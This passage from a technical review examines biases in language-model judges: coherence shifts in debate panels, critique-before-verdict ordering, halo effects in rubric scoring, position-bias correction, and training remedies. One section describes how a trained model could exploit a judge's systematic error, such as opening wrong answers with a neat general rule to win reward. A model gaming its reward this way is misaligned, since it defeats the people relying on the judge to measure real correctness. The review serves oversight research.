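Judges in the minority abandoned correct beliefs more often than incorrect ones. In panels of three, 25.8% of minority judges with a true belief abandoned the right answer, while 17.7% of those with a false belief adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and it reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas, where 11.1% of correct and 27.8% of incorrect minority judges switched in groups of seven. The original difference might mean that false positions are more persuasive, but the team suggests that copies of Claude may simply commit more strongly to a false planted belief than to a true one.

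Discussing the debate barely changed the accuracy of 127 human judges, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Voting worked better than discussion. Carro and colleagues put people who had judged the same debate separately into groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The accuracy of these answers rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident judges' votes counted for more.

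A judge can keep its view through a second round of discussion without being entrenched. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decide whether a set of evidence supported a claim. One acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as a domain expert. They judged each of 1,950 claims separately, then read one another's arguments and judged again. Second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with correctness.

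Those figures could reflect entrenchment, but an unbiased judge could also produce them. All three copies had the same evidence from the start, and Ji found that their second-round arguments added little to what they had already written. A judge that learns nothing new should keep the same confidence. Confidence was already only weakly linked to correctness in the first round, when a randomly chosen correct answer had a 53.5% chance of carrying more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This rose to 60.6% in the second round, so the exchange slightly strengthened the link.

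The effect of speaking order is better evidence that early arguments had extra influence. The panel leaned towards finding the claim unsupported when the sceptic spoke first and supported when the advocate did. Accuracy varied by 1.6 to 8.0 percentage points across the six possible orders, depending on the dataset. Since the copies formed their first opinions independently, order could matter only once they read one another's arguments. They may have judged the later arguments in light of the first, or simply paid the first more attention.

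## Studies of critiques, rubric scores and reward models

A judge that scores ordinary answers usually works without debaters. It may instead use a critique or score the answer on several criteria separately. An early lean could affect the critique, the verdict or the scores.

### Critique before or after the verdict

When a judge writes its critique before its verdict, the verdict can draw on everything in the critique, including its mistakes. A lean that forms while the judge reads the answer could affect the first lines of the critique, then which faults the judge mentions next, and so the verdict. If the verdict comes first, the lean can still determine it directly, but the critique can't affect it. The critique may then leave out the real reason for the verdict, as when judges failed to mention the dates that had changed their choices.

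Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions to compare these formats. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria. A judge checked the answer against one criterion per call, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. It gave a critique then a verdict, a verdict then a critique, or only a verdict. A larger model then graded the trained models on four test sets, for a total of 16 settings per format.

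Verdict then critique had the best mean score in 12 of the 16 settings, including two ties. The other two formats each led or tied in three. With the weaker judge, verdict then critique was best or tied in all eight settings, and it beat critique then verdict by an average of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-OSS-20B, it was best or tied in only four of eight, and the average difference was close to zero.

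Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weak judge's verdict. If so, dropping the critique should help about as much as moving it to the end. With the weaker judge, the verdict-only format beat critique-then-verdict in only four of eight settings, and its average score across all eight was 0.008 higher. Verdict-then-critique averaged another 0.010 higher, even though no critique could have influenced the verdict in either of these two formats. So anchoring can explain less than half of verdict-then-critique's advantage over critique-then-verdict. The rest could come from chance differences between training runs or from the prompts, since the verdict-only prompt told the judge to leave the explanation empty.

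The critiques also count against a strong anchoring effect. If a judge is anchored by the critique it has just written, its verdict should agree with that critique. But when another model checked, critiques supported their verdicts less often when the judge wrote the critique first than when it gave the verdict first, in seven of eight settings. A judge that gives its verdict first can write a critique to fit it, which is also a problem for methods that train judges on the quality of their rationales.

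Putting the verdict first made judges correctly pass more of the criteria that answers met, but also wrongly pass more of those they didn't. Anchoring on poor critiques should cause errors in both directions, so removing it should have reduced both kinds. The change looks like a lower threshold for passing a criterion, perhaps because writing a critique first encourages a judge to look for faults.

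The advantage was also unreliable in a larger model. When Qwen2.5-7B was both the trained model and the judge, putting the verdict before the critique scored 0.001 to 0.009 higher than the reverse order on three test sets, but 0.035 lower on the fourth.

None of these comparisons measures the judge's lean before it writes its critique. A better test would record that lean, then check whether the critique overstates faults when the judge leans against the answer and understates them when it leans in favour. Another approach is to give the judge an earlier judgment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares scores given with and without the record of a previous evaluation. The record contains fields besides the previous score, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole record rather than the score alone.

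### A critic that reads the answer first

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested critiques from a model other than the judge. A strong model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a grid puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. The same model, in a second role as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer. Both roles spoke for two rounds, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy condition, only the proposer spoke. Neither role had to defend an answer it initially thought was wrong, so forced dishonesty did not put consultancy at a disadvantage.

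The measure was macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that marks every answer correct has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 41%. The table also shows how often the judge had done some checking of its own when it reached the right verdict.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
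|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that benefited, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

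The gain was larger when the judge did worse without a critic. With a simpler judge prompt, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With both that prompt and Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, it fell to 1.9 and was no longer significant. Scores with a critic barely changed across these versions, while consultancy scores rose.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that benefited, judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions whether they read the full debate or only the answer and the critic's opening. This could mean that the judges had settled on a verdict after the opening, or that the rebuttals added nothing new. In the weakest pairing, the rebuttals moved 104 of 988 verdicts from rejection to endorsement and 28 the other way, with no gain in macro-F1. Late speeches could evidently change that judge's verdicts, but they did not reliably make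 them more accurate.

The researchers conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. But both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show that checking matters. A judge that always copied the critic's verdict would have the critic's macro-F1, and the judges in the successful pairings came within three points of it. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge alone, so even perfect use of its verdict would have barely improved the judge's score.

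### Is frame inheritance a coherence shift?

To see how judges reached their verdicts, the researchers had Claude Opus label the transcripts, with no human check of the labels. They used four categories:

- **Verification:** the judge does its own work, such as tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule from the examples.
- **Shortcut:** the judge relies on the transcript, for instance by repeating a speaker's claim as if it had checked it.
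- **Frame inheritance:** the judge accepts the proposer's rule or way of dividing up the problem, and checks the answer against that instead of the original task.
- **Rationalisation:** the judge constructs an argument for a wrong verdict.

On the puzzles, 89% to 100% of wrongful endorsements involved frame inheritance. On code, the two unsuccessful judges mostly took shortcuts. Between 67% and 100% of wrongful rejections were labelled as rationalisation, but this is weak evidence of a coherence shift. The label applies only to errors, and a judge that reasons honestly from a false premise also constructs an argument for a wrong verdict.

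Frame inheritance sounds more like a coherence shift because the judge accepts an idea early and then uses it to check everything else. In one puzzle, a consultant described the correct output as four copies of the input, some flipped. Opus 4.5, the judge, rechecked rows that the consultant had already checked, then endorsed a grid with 165 wrong cells. One of the puzzle's examples contradicted the description, but the judge never tested the description against that example.

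The judge didn't look at that example, whereas in a coherence shift it would have looked at it and underrated it. The search agents that gave a wrong name similarly stopped before opening an opposing document. An early lean could cause a judge to stop checking, but so could trust in the proposer or the lack of another rule to test.

Opus 4.5's paired verdicts are better explained by deference to the proposer than by an early lean. When it saw only the answers, it rejected 53 of 119. After reading the proposer's defences, it endorsed 39 of those 53, and it moved from endorsement to rejection only three times. A judge that read each defence in light of its own first impression should have kept more of its rejections. The net effect was 22 fewer wrongful rejections and 14 more wrongful endorsements, so the defences also carried some information. However, the judge read each answer and its defence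 in one prompt, so it may not have formed a firm view of the answer before it reached the defence.

Frame inheritance also appeared in 85% to 100% of the reviews in which critics endorsed a wrong answer, even though their job was to scrutinise it. The critics had read the proposer's solution first. Asking them to derive a rule before seeing the solution would test whether this order causes the frame inheritance.

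One code transcript looks more like a coherence shift, because the judge misread the evidence in favour of its conclusion. A program printed 4 instead of 1 when its input was 0, and the critic pointed out this error. The gpt-oss-20B judge replied that the program had a special case that printed 1, though no such case existed, and endorsed the program with 0.99 confidence. But judges also misread code when nobody had suggested the conclusion they reached. Qwen3.5-35B invented a bug in a correct program after both the proposer and the critic had called it correct.

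Code is unusually well suited to testing this because a program's output is a matter of fact. A tester could ask the judge what the program prints for an input of 0, first in a fresh context, then after a speech for the program and after a speech against it. Attributing the speeches to sources with different levels of authority would help separate a coherence shift from deference.

### The halo effect

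Teachers who like an essay overall may give it too much credit for grammar. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects scores that should be separate. It closely resembles a coherence shift, with the criteria as the evidence and the overall impression as the emerging verdict. But researchers usually measure the halo effect from a single set of scores, so they can't see whether any score has changed.

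Good essays tend to be good in several respects, so correlated scores alone don't show a halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. If the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument and a judge gives 160 for both, each residual (the actual score minus the predicted one) is +40. Residual halo is the average correlation between the residuals on different criteria.

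In this pre-registered audit, 12 judges each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on five criteria. Their mean residual halo was 0.264. Sunkavalli planned to compare this with the residual halo of trained human raters on two sets of English essays, then ran an unplanned check in which the judges scored the same English essays.

| Comparison | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: judges on Brazilian essays, humans on English essays | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
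| Later check: both on the first English set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Later check: both on the second English set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The planned comparison suggested that judges have at least as much halo as people, but in the later check no judge exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. The human scores on the Brazilian essays also had a residual halo of 0.48, higher than that of 11 of the 12 judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the check came after an independent review criticised the planned comparison.

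Adding the judges to the statistical model was enough to raise the English raters' figures from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. A likely reason is that 11 judges outnumber two people when the model estimates an essay's quality. A person who thinks more highly of an essay than the judges do will have positive residuals on every criterion, even if each score is fair. Residual halo can therefore include honest disagreement about the whole essay.

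Comparing a judge's scores when it rates all criteria in one call with its scores when it rates each in a separate call avoids much of this difficulty, because the judge is compared with itself. On 125 essays, separate calls reduced the median residual halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six. So a judge that sees its earlier scores seems to give later scores that are closer to them. The remaining halo could come from the judge's overall impression of the essay, since it still reads the whole essay in every call.

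The scores are public, so someone could compare the later scores with those given in separate calls, splitting the essays by whether their first score was high or low. If the scores differed, the judge might still be repeating similar numbers rather than seeing the essay differently. The replies were too short for judges to reason before scoring, so the audit can't show whether writing a critique first would strengthen or weaken the halo effect.

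### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

If the halo effect distorts scores, judging each criterion separately should make verdicts more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites the effect as a reason to judge criteria separately. The study had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge 5,003 combinations of text and criterion, with the criteria for each text judged both separately and together. The texts came from nine sets with human labels, including essays, chemistry answers and dialogues. Testing three models on nine sets gives 27 comparisons of accuracy.

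Only four of the 27 comparisons showed a significant difference, two in favor of each method. Reading the whole rubric at once raised accuracy on learner essays by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It lowered Luna's accuracy on long answers to everyday questions by 5.3 points and Gemini's accuracy on ratings of assistant replies by 4.5. The two methods were equivalent to within five points in 16 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive.

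The method did affect individual verdicts. Depending on the judge, 12% to 24% of verdicts changed between methods, compared with 7% to 14% when the researchers repeated the whole-rubric requests on a tenth of the texts. On that tenth, agreement between the two methods was 3.5 to 10.3 points lower than agreement between the two whole-rubric runs. The researchers ran the two methods eight days apart, so model updates could account for some of the difference.

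Similar accuracy doesn't rule out a halo. An overall impression can improve a score on a criterion that is hard to judge directly, if texts that are good in other respects usually meet that criterion too. It can also make a judge miss the one serious flaw in a good text, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. The scores for the learner essays may have improved for another reason, since both judges scored these essays far too harshly, and did so less when given the whole rubric. To find a halo, a study would have to look separately at the weak points of good texts and the strong points of poor ones.

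*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that each added criterion creates more ways for criteria to interfere with one another. Going from five criteria to ten raises the number of pairs from ten to 45. Rao and Callison-Burch's results show no sign that harm grows with the number of criteria. The dialogues with ten criteria showed no significant change for any judge, while Luna's loss came on a set with only three. But only 25 dialogues had ten criteria, so the study could have missed even a fairly large effect.

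Weaker judges seem to be affected more. When Zhang and colleagues had their judges assess all the criteria together, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and Qwen2.5-3B marked more criteria as met. This increase was larger in the early and middle parts of the rubric than near the end, but it should have grown down the list if earlier verdicts were making later ones more likely to be "met". Most of it must therefore have another cause, such as less careful checking when there are more criteria to assess at once.

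### When the verdict is a reward

Rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it, whereas wrongly withholding a reward usually just slows learning. On hard problems, most rewards can go to wrong answers even if the judge endorses only a moderate share of them. For example, if a model is right 20% of the time and the judge endorses 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, then 18 correct and 24 wrong answers out of every 100 earn a reward.

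Training can still work in this example, because a correct answer is three times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. A systematic error that the model can exploit is more dangerous. If the judge endorses 95% of wrong answers that open with a neat general rule, the model can earn more reward by using that opening than by being right. A judge that inherits frames could have this weakness.

Wrongful rejections are harder to exploit. If a judge rejects one style of correct answer, the model can still earn its reward with another. Wrongful rejections do serious harm when the judge rejects every correct answer to a question. In the training method that Zhang and colleagues used, a model learns by comparing the rewards for several answers to the same question, so it learns nothing from a question if all the rewards are the same.

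The number of wrongful endorsements alone doesn't determine how well training works. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique passed more unmet criteria than those that wrote the critique first, yet they often trained better models. The weaker judge also passed more unmet criteria when it assessed the whole rubric at once, but that usually trained worse models. It may matter more whether the model can predict which wrong answers will pass. A test could hold the content of wrong answers fixed, vary only their openings, and measure how often the judge endorses each version before and after training.

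## Tests of changes to procedure and training

A remedy for coherence shifting has to keep a judge's rating of each piece of evidence steady as its lean changes. No published study seems to have measured whether any remedy achieves this in a model judge. Researchers have tested most of the candidate remedies on related biases, but not the most direct remedy, which is to have the judge rate each speech separately.

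| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Tests on models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite side | Neglect of one side | Nearby biases only | A longer prompt |
| Averaging over both orders | Position bias | Nearby bias only | Twice as many calls |
| Statistical correction | Position bias | Nearby bias only | Many comparisons, some human labels |
| Panels of judges | Errors that differ between judges | Accuracy only | One call per judge |
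| Separate rating of each speech | A lean that forms during reading | None | Many short calls |
| Rewards for sound reasons | Right verdicts for bad reasons | Nearby biases only | Human reasons or extra checking models |
| Training on ideal updates | Updates of the wrong size | Other tasks only | Cases with known probabilities |
| Prompts and training to seek opposing evidence | One-sided choice of evidence | Nearby bias only | Longer reasoning |
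| Mixing steered copies of a model | Leading questions | Nearby bias only | Access to the model's activations |

### Considering the opposite side

Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that coherence shifts cause systematic errors in trials, and that understanding the mechanism makes it possible to design procedures to counter them. One candidate is to tell people to consider the opposite side before they decide. In a constraint network, this instruction would add input to the losing verdict, which would raise the ratings of the evidence for it. But when the evidence is tied, the network settles on whichever verdict starts slightly ahead, so too much added input would reverse the shift instead of removing it.

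In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) proposed that considering any plausible alternative would work as well as considering the opposite, because it prompts people to imagine several outcomes. A debate judge has only two answers to choose from, but it can still look for alternative explanations of a single piece of evidence.

Studies of related biases suggest that considering both sides has only a small benefit. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) had 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Sweden assess whether an eyewitness's previous conviction affected his credibility. Having the judges give reasons for and against reduced bias slightly, and only among the professionals, though neither group had much bias to remove. In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*, students acted as expert witnesses for the prosecution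 or the defence. Telling them to consider arguments on both sides did not eliminate their bias towards the side that had hired them.

Asking models to be careful or impartial had little effect in the Polish criminal cases. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested a method closer to considering the opposite. It examined judges that picked a side on a claim even though the evidence was mixed and their instructions allowed an undecided verdict. In one condition, the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with the list in front of it. In most of the cases where a judge still picked a side, its own list included evidence against that side. For two open-weight judges, this happened in fewer than half of such cases (27 of 58 and 13 of 37).

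A model can therefore consider the opposite side and still rule against it. The lists record which side each item supports but not how strongly, so a reluctance to answer "undecided" would look the same as a coherence shift. Asking the model how strong each item is, and comparing the answer with a rating of the same item on its own, would help tell the two apart.

### Averaging over both orders

To average out position bias, the judge compares two answers in both orders and a program averages the two probabilities for the same answer:

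probability of A = ½ × [P(first slot wins, A first) + 1 − P(first slot wins, B first)]

If the judge gives the first slot 80% when A is in it and 60% when B is in it, A gets 80% and 40%, an average of 60%.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,850 pairs with JEV, one of the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues audited. Averaging raised JEV's accuracy from 89.89% to 90.65% (95% interval for the gain, 0.00 to 1.57 points). When JEV chose among four answers, averaging over four arrangements lowered its accuracy from 72% to 70%.

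Averaging helped more with judges that flip while confident. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 52% of the verdicts that flipped, compared with 3% (3 of 95) for JEV. Averaging made Gemini's confidence a better guide to its errors. The chance that a random wrong verdict had lower confidence than a random right one rose from 82% to 91% for Gemini but stayed at about 86% for JEV. For most purposes, averaging makes a judge more robust but not much more accurate.

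Averaging a judge's results from two orders of the evidence removes a coherence shift only if the orders create opposite leans. In the worked example with four items, the shifting judge's 78% and 22% average to the correct 50%. But if the second run exactly reverses the first order, the results are 78% and 59%, which average to 68%. Both of these orders open with an item for A, so both errors favour A and don't cancel.

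Li and colleagues also tried accepting JEV's verdict only when its averaged confidence was at least 0.9, and otherwise asking the more expensive GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, this combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone.

A coherence shift could get past this safeguard, because it makes a judge confident in cases that are actually close. Style had a similar effect. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was more elaborately written, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was.

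### Estimating position bias

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, estimate position bias and subtract it. They give each competing model a quality score and each judge a single position term, b:

log odds of preferring X to Y = score of X − score of Y ± b

The sign is plus if X's answer comes first and minus if it comes second. The judge doesn't need to see every pair in both orders. Suppose it sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. If we add the log odds that the judge prefers the first answer in each pair, the scores cancel and leave 3b.

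Simple averaging distorts these scores. If X is better than Y by 1 and b is 1, the judge prefers X 88% of the time when X comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.80 rather than 1. If X is better than Z by 2, the same calculation gives 1.67. The averaged gaps don't add up either, since two steps of 0.80 make 1.60, not 1.67.

DIAL then uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared ranking towards human preferences. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. In one test with five order-sensitive judges, they swapped the usual order in only 5% of comparisons. DIAL's predictions of human preferences stayed stable, but the predictions of a method that ignored order became much worse.

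DIAL could miss a coherence shift because a constant position term can't represent it. Suppose X's answer is better than Y's by 1 in log odds. If the judge reads X's answer first, it leans toward X and then underrates Y's answer, which adds 0.5 to X's lead. If it reads Y's answer first, it leans against Y and then overrates X's answer, which also adds 0.5. The log odds are 1.5 in both orders, so DIAL would estimate no position bias and a quality gap of 1.5. Human comparisons could shrink the exaggerated gap, but the judge would still weigh the evidence the same way.

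### Panels of judges

A panel helps if its members make different errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes the dependence between judges' errors with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In its model, a majority vote of the same three judges would be right only 80.5% of the time if ρ were 0.7.

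Real correlations were about this high or higher. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the correlation ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Predictions that assumed independence missed the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points. Allowing for correlation cut the error to 0.8 points.

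The smallest Qwen3 judge was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A single vote was worse than a coin flip, so adding independent votes would have lowered accuracy, and the small gain can't show that dependence between votes reduced the benefit of voting. The panels that mixed different models are more informative, and they were less accurate than they would have been if their votes were independent.

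The members of a panel usually read the same opening speech, so they could all form the same early lean and make correlated errors. Giving half the panel the speeches in a different order would vary their leans at no extra cost, but nobody seems to have tested whether this makes their errors less correlated. The members should also vote before any discussion, since many judges in the minority on Carro and colleagues' panels gave in to the majority.

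### Rating each speech in a fresh context

An early lean can't affect a later speech if the judge never sees the two together. A protocol based on this idea would have four steps:

1. Ask the judge for the probability of A before any speech, and convert it to log odds.
2. Open a fresh context for each speech, showing only the question, the two answers and that speech. Ask how much more probable the evidence in the speech would be if A were right than if B were. Tell the judge to leave out its own opinion of the answers, which the first step has already counted.
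3. Repeat each rating several times, swapping the labels of the answers half the time, and average the log ratios.
4. Have a program add the averages to the starting log odds and convert the total to a probability.

For a debate with six speeches, rating each speech and the starting probability ten times each would take 70 calls instead of one, although each call would be short. Fresh contexts would also prevent the carry-over between cases that Temkit measured.

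The closest existing tests used a separate call for each criterion, not for each speech. This roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's audit but did not reliably improve accuracy in Rao and Callison-Burch's study.

Rebuttals cause the most trouble. Suppose A's debater cites a payment record with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of A, and B's debater then proves that the record came from a software test, which makes it worthless. The fair ratio for the whole exchange is 1, so a judge that starts at 50% should stay there. But a judge that reads only the reply learns that some record it has never seen came from a test. That favours neither answer, so the judge gives the reply a ratio of 1.

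| What the judge reads in one context | Likelihood ratios for A | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and reply separately | 4 and 1 | 80% |
| Claim and reply together, weighed fairly | 1 | 50% |
| Claim and reply together, reply underrated | 2 | 67% |

When the judge rates a claim and its reply together, it can understand the reply again, but it may also lean toward the claim and then give the reply too little weight. That lean can't affect how it rates the rest of the debate, though. If both debaters make the same number of refuted claims, the remaining errors may cancel out.

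However, a debater could exploit the errors by making more claims than its opponent. If A's debater makes three claims and B's makes one, and the judge underrates every reply as in the table, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 4, which puts A at 80% even though all four claims were refuted. If the judge leans towards whichever side it reads first, this advantage would shrink if each exchange were also shown with the reply first, with the reply quoting the claim it answers.

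The protocol discards other information that a careful judge would use. It counts an argument twice if a debater repeats it in a later speech, and it does not lower a debater's credibility after a false claim. A separate model could group related passages before the ratings begin, but the larger each group is, the more an early lean can affect its rating.

### Rewarding sound reasons

Developers can also train judges to weigh evidence better. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a judge gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a careful comparison. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a reward for reasons that match those of human experts. They broke each expert's explanation into separate points, such as "this advert exceeds the 100-character limit". The judge listed its reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict, and another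 model matched each reason to at most one of the expert's points.

The reward was 0 for a wrong verdict and otherwise equaled a score for the judge's reasons. The score, average precision, is higher when the reasons that match the expert's come early in the list. Suppose the expert made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If only the fourth and fifth reasons match, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

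Rewarding both the reasons and the verdict, rather than the verdict alone, raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 79.1% for Qwen3-14B and from 75.7% to 82.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

The most relevant result concerns one-sided reasons, which praise one answer without comparing it with the other. Training on verdicts alone raised their share from 18% to 62%, while the combined reward cut it to 0.05%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge trained only on verdicts often picks a winner first and then praises it. An early lean would produce this pattern, but so might a judge that compares the answers properly and then lists the reasons that are easiest to write, because its training doesn't reward better ones.

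The human reasons may also be biased, because experts wrote them to explain a preference, and the Quest experiments found that people's ratings shift towards the verdict they prefer. A judge that learns to match such reasons could learn the same shift. However, the reward gives credit for noting a fault in the winner if the expert mentioned one. In one example, both the expert and OpenAI's o3 preferred an advert while noting that it left out a required idea.

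Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid the need for human reasons. Their method, Decision Certificate Supervision, uses other models to score a judge's explanation in three ways:

- **Soundness:** whether the answers support the explanation's claims, and whether its conclusions follow.
- **Coverage:** whether it deals with the important differences between the answers, as listed by a model that hasn't seen the verdict.
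- **Decision support:** whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one high score can't make up for a very low one. For each question, Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments and trained the judge to prefer right verdicts to wrong ones. When all eight verdicts were right, they trained it to prefer the best explanation to the worst. These same-verdict pairs made up about 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs.

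The trained judges were also less sensitive to order, although the training included no swapped pairs. On a test set of 2,000 comparisons, agreement between the two orders rose from 61.2% to 74.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.9% to 81.4% for Qwen3-8B. Another test measured whether the judge's explanation changed when an important detail in one answer was changed. After training, Llama updated its assessment 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%, and repeated an outdated claim 11.1% of the time, down from 34.0%.

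This editing test could be adapted to look for coherence shifts. A tester would make some edits that help the judge's favourite and others that hurt it equally, then compare how far each kind moves the judge's assessment. If there is a coherence shift, the helpful edits would move the assessment more.

The decision-support score may itself encourage coherence shifts, because it is highest when every criterion favours the winner. For code, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose A is better on the first two and B on the last two. An honest explanation has a margin of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 for A, which the method converts to a score of (1 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.65. If the judge falsely says A is also clearer, the margin rises to 0.60 and the score to 0.80. The other two scores should penalise the false claim, but may not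 do so on a criterion as subjective as clarity.

Better explanations also don't guarantee better weighing. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't show whether the explanations reflect how the judge decides. Judges in *The Silent Judge* (2025) did not mention the labels that had changed their verdicts, and the same was true in most of Marioriyad and colleagues' tests.

### Why training for consistent verdicts is not enough

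A developer could instead train a judge on swapped pairs and reward it for choosing the same answer both times. This training could succeed completely and still leave the coherence shift in place. For example, the constraint network with two items for A and one for B is unaffected by reading order, so it always chooses A and would earn the full reward. It still cuts the rating of B's item almost in half.

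Training for consistency could strengthen the shift. Suppose A is better by 0.2 in log odds, and whichever answer comes first gains 0.5. The judge gives A a probability of 67% when A comes first and 43% when it comes second, so its verdict flips. If the judge learns to exaggerate the merits of the better answer until the gap is 0.6, the probabilities become 75% and 52%. The verdict no longer flips, but the position bias is as large as before, and the judge now also distorts the evidence.

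Requiring a correct verdict in both orders would stop the developer from rewarding a judge that is consistently wrong. But a judge can still reach the right verdict with distorted ratings, and the distortion will do harm on a new question where the judge's first impression is wrong.

To train against the shift directly, a judge could rate the same independent piece of evidence once after an opening for A and once after an equally strong opening for B, and lose reward for any difference between the ratings. The judge might learn to give consistent ratings but ignore them when it decides, so the reward should also compare how far the evidence moves its log odds after each opening.

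### Training on ideal updates

In 2025, Linlu Qiu and colleagues proposed Bayesian teaching, which trains a model on each step of an ideal reasoner's learning. In their main task, an assistant recommends flights to a simulated user and must infer the user's preferences from a series of choices. A program calculates the ideal probabilities after each choice, and the language model learns to imitate the program's recommendations. Although some early recommendations are wrong because the program has seen little evidence, Qiu and colleagues found that imitating the program worked better than training on the correct answers, and that the improvement carried over to other tasks.

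To adapt this to a judge, developers would need cases with known likelihood ratios. In the first order of the worked example, training on the even-handed judge's probabilities would correct the shifting judge by 8, 22 and 28 points at the last three stages. A label for the final verdict alone would not show at which stage the judge went wrong. The ideal final probability is also the same whatever order the evidence comes in, so this training would discourage order effects without a separate reward.

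Real speeches don't come with likelihood ratios, so a judge could learn to combine stated numbers correctly and still underrate a persuasive paragraph that opposes its lean. One partial solution is to generate testimony from simulated witnesses of known reliability, write it up as ordinary prose, train the judge on it, and check whether the training carries over to real debates. So far, the evidence for Bayesian teaching comes from tasks that involve learning preferences, not judging arguments.

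### Finding and using opposing evidence

Some judges can search, run code or question a debater, so they also choose what evidence they see. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a game from psychology to test how models choose evidence. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6. It guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. If the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the model guesses "even numbers in order", proposing 1, 2, 3 will expose the mistake, but 8, 10, 12 won't, because it fits both rules.

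Two prompts encouraged tests that could disprove the model's guess. Think-in-Opposites told the model to reverse one property of its last example. Dual-Goal told it to find two complementary rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. The table gives the average share of games in which the model found the rule.

| Models | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
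| Six with a reasoning step | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without one | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The prompts worked mainly for models that reason before they answer, and Dual-Goal lowered the average for the others. Reasoning also became longer, with Qwen3-8B writing 58% more text per turn under Think-in-Opposites.

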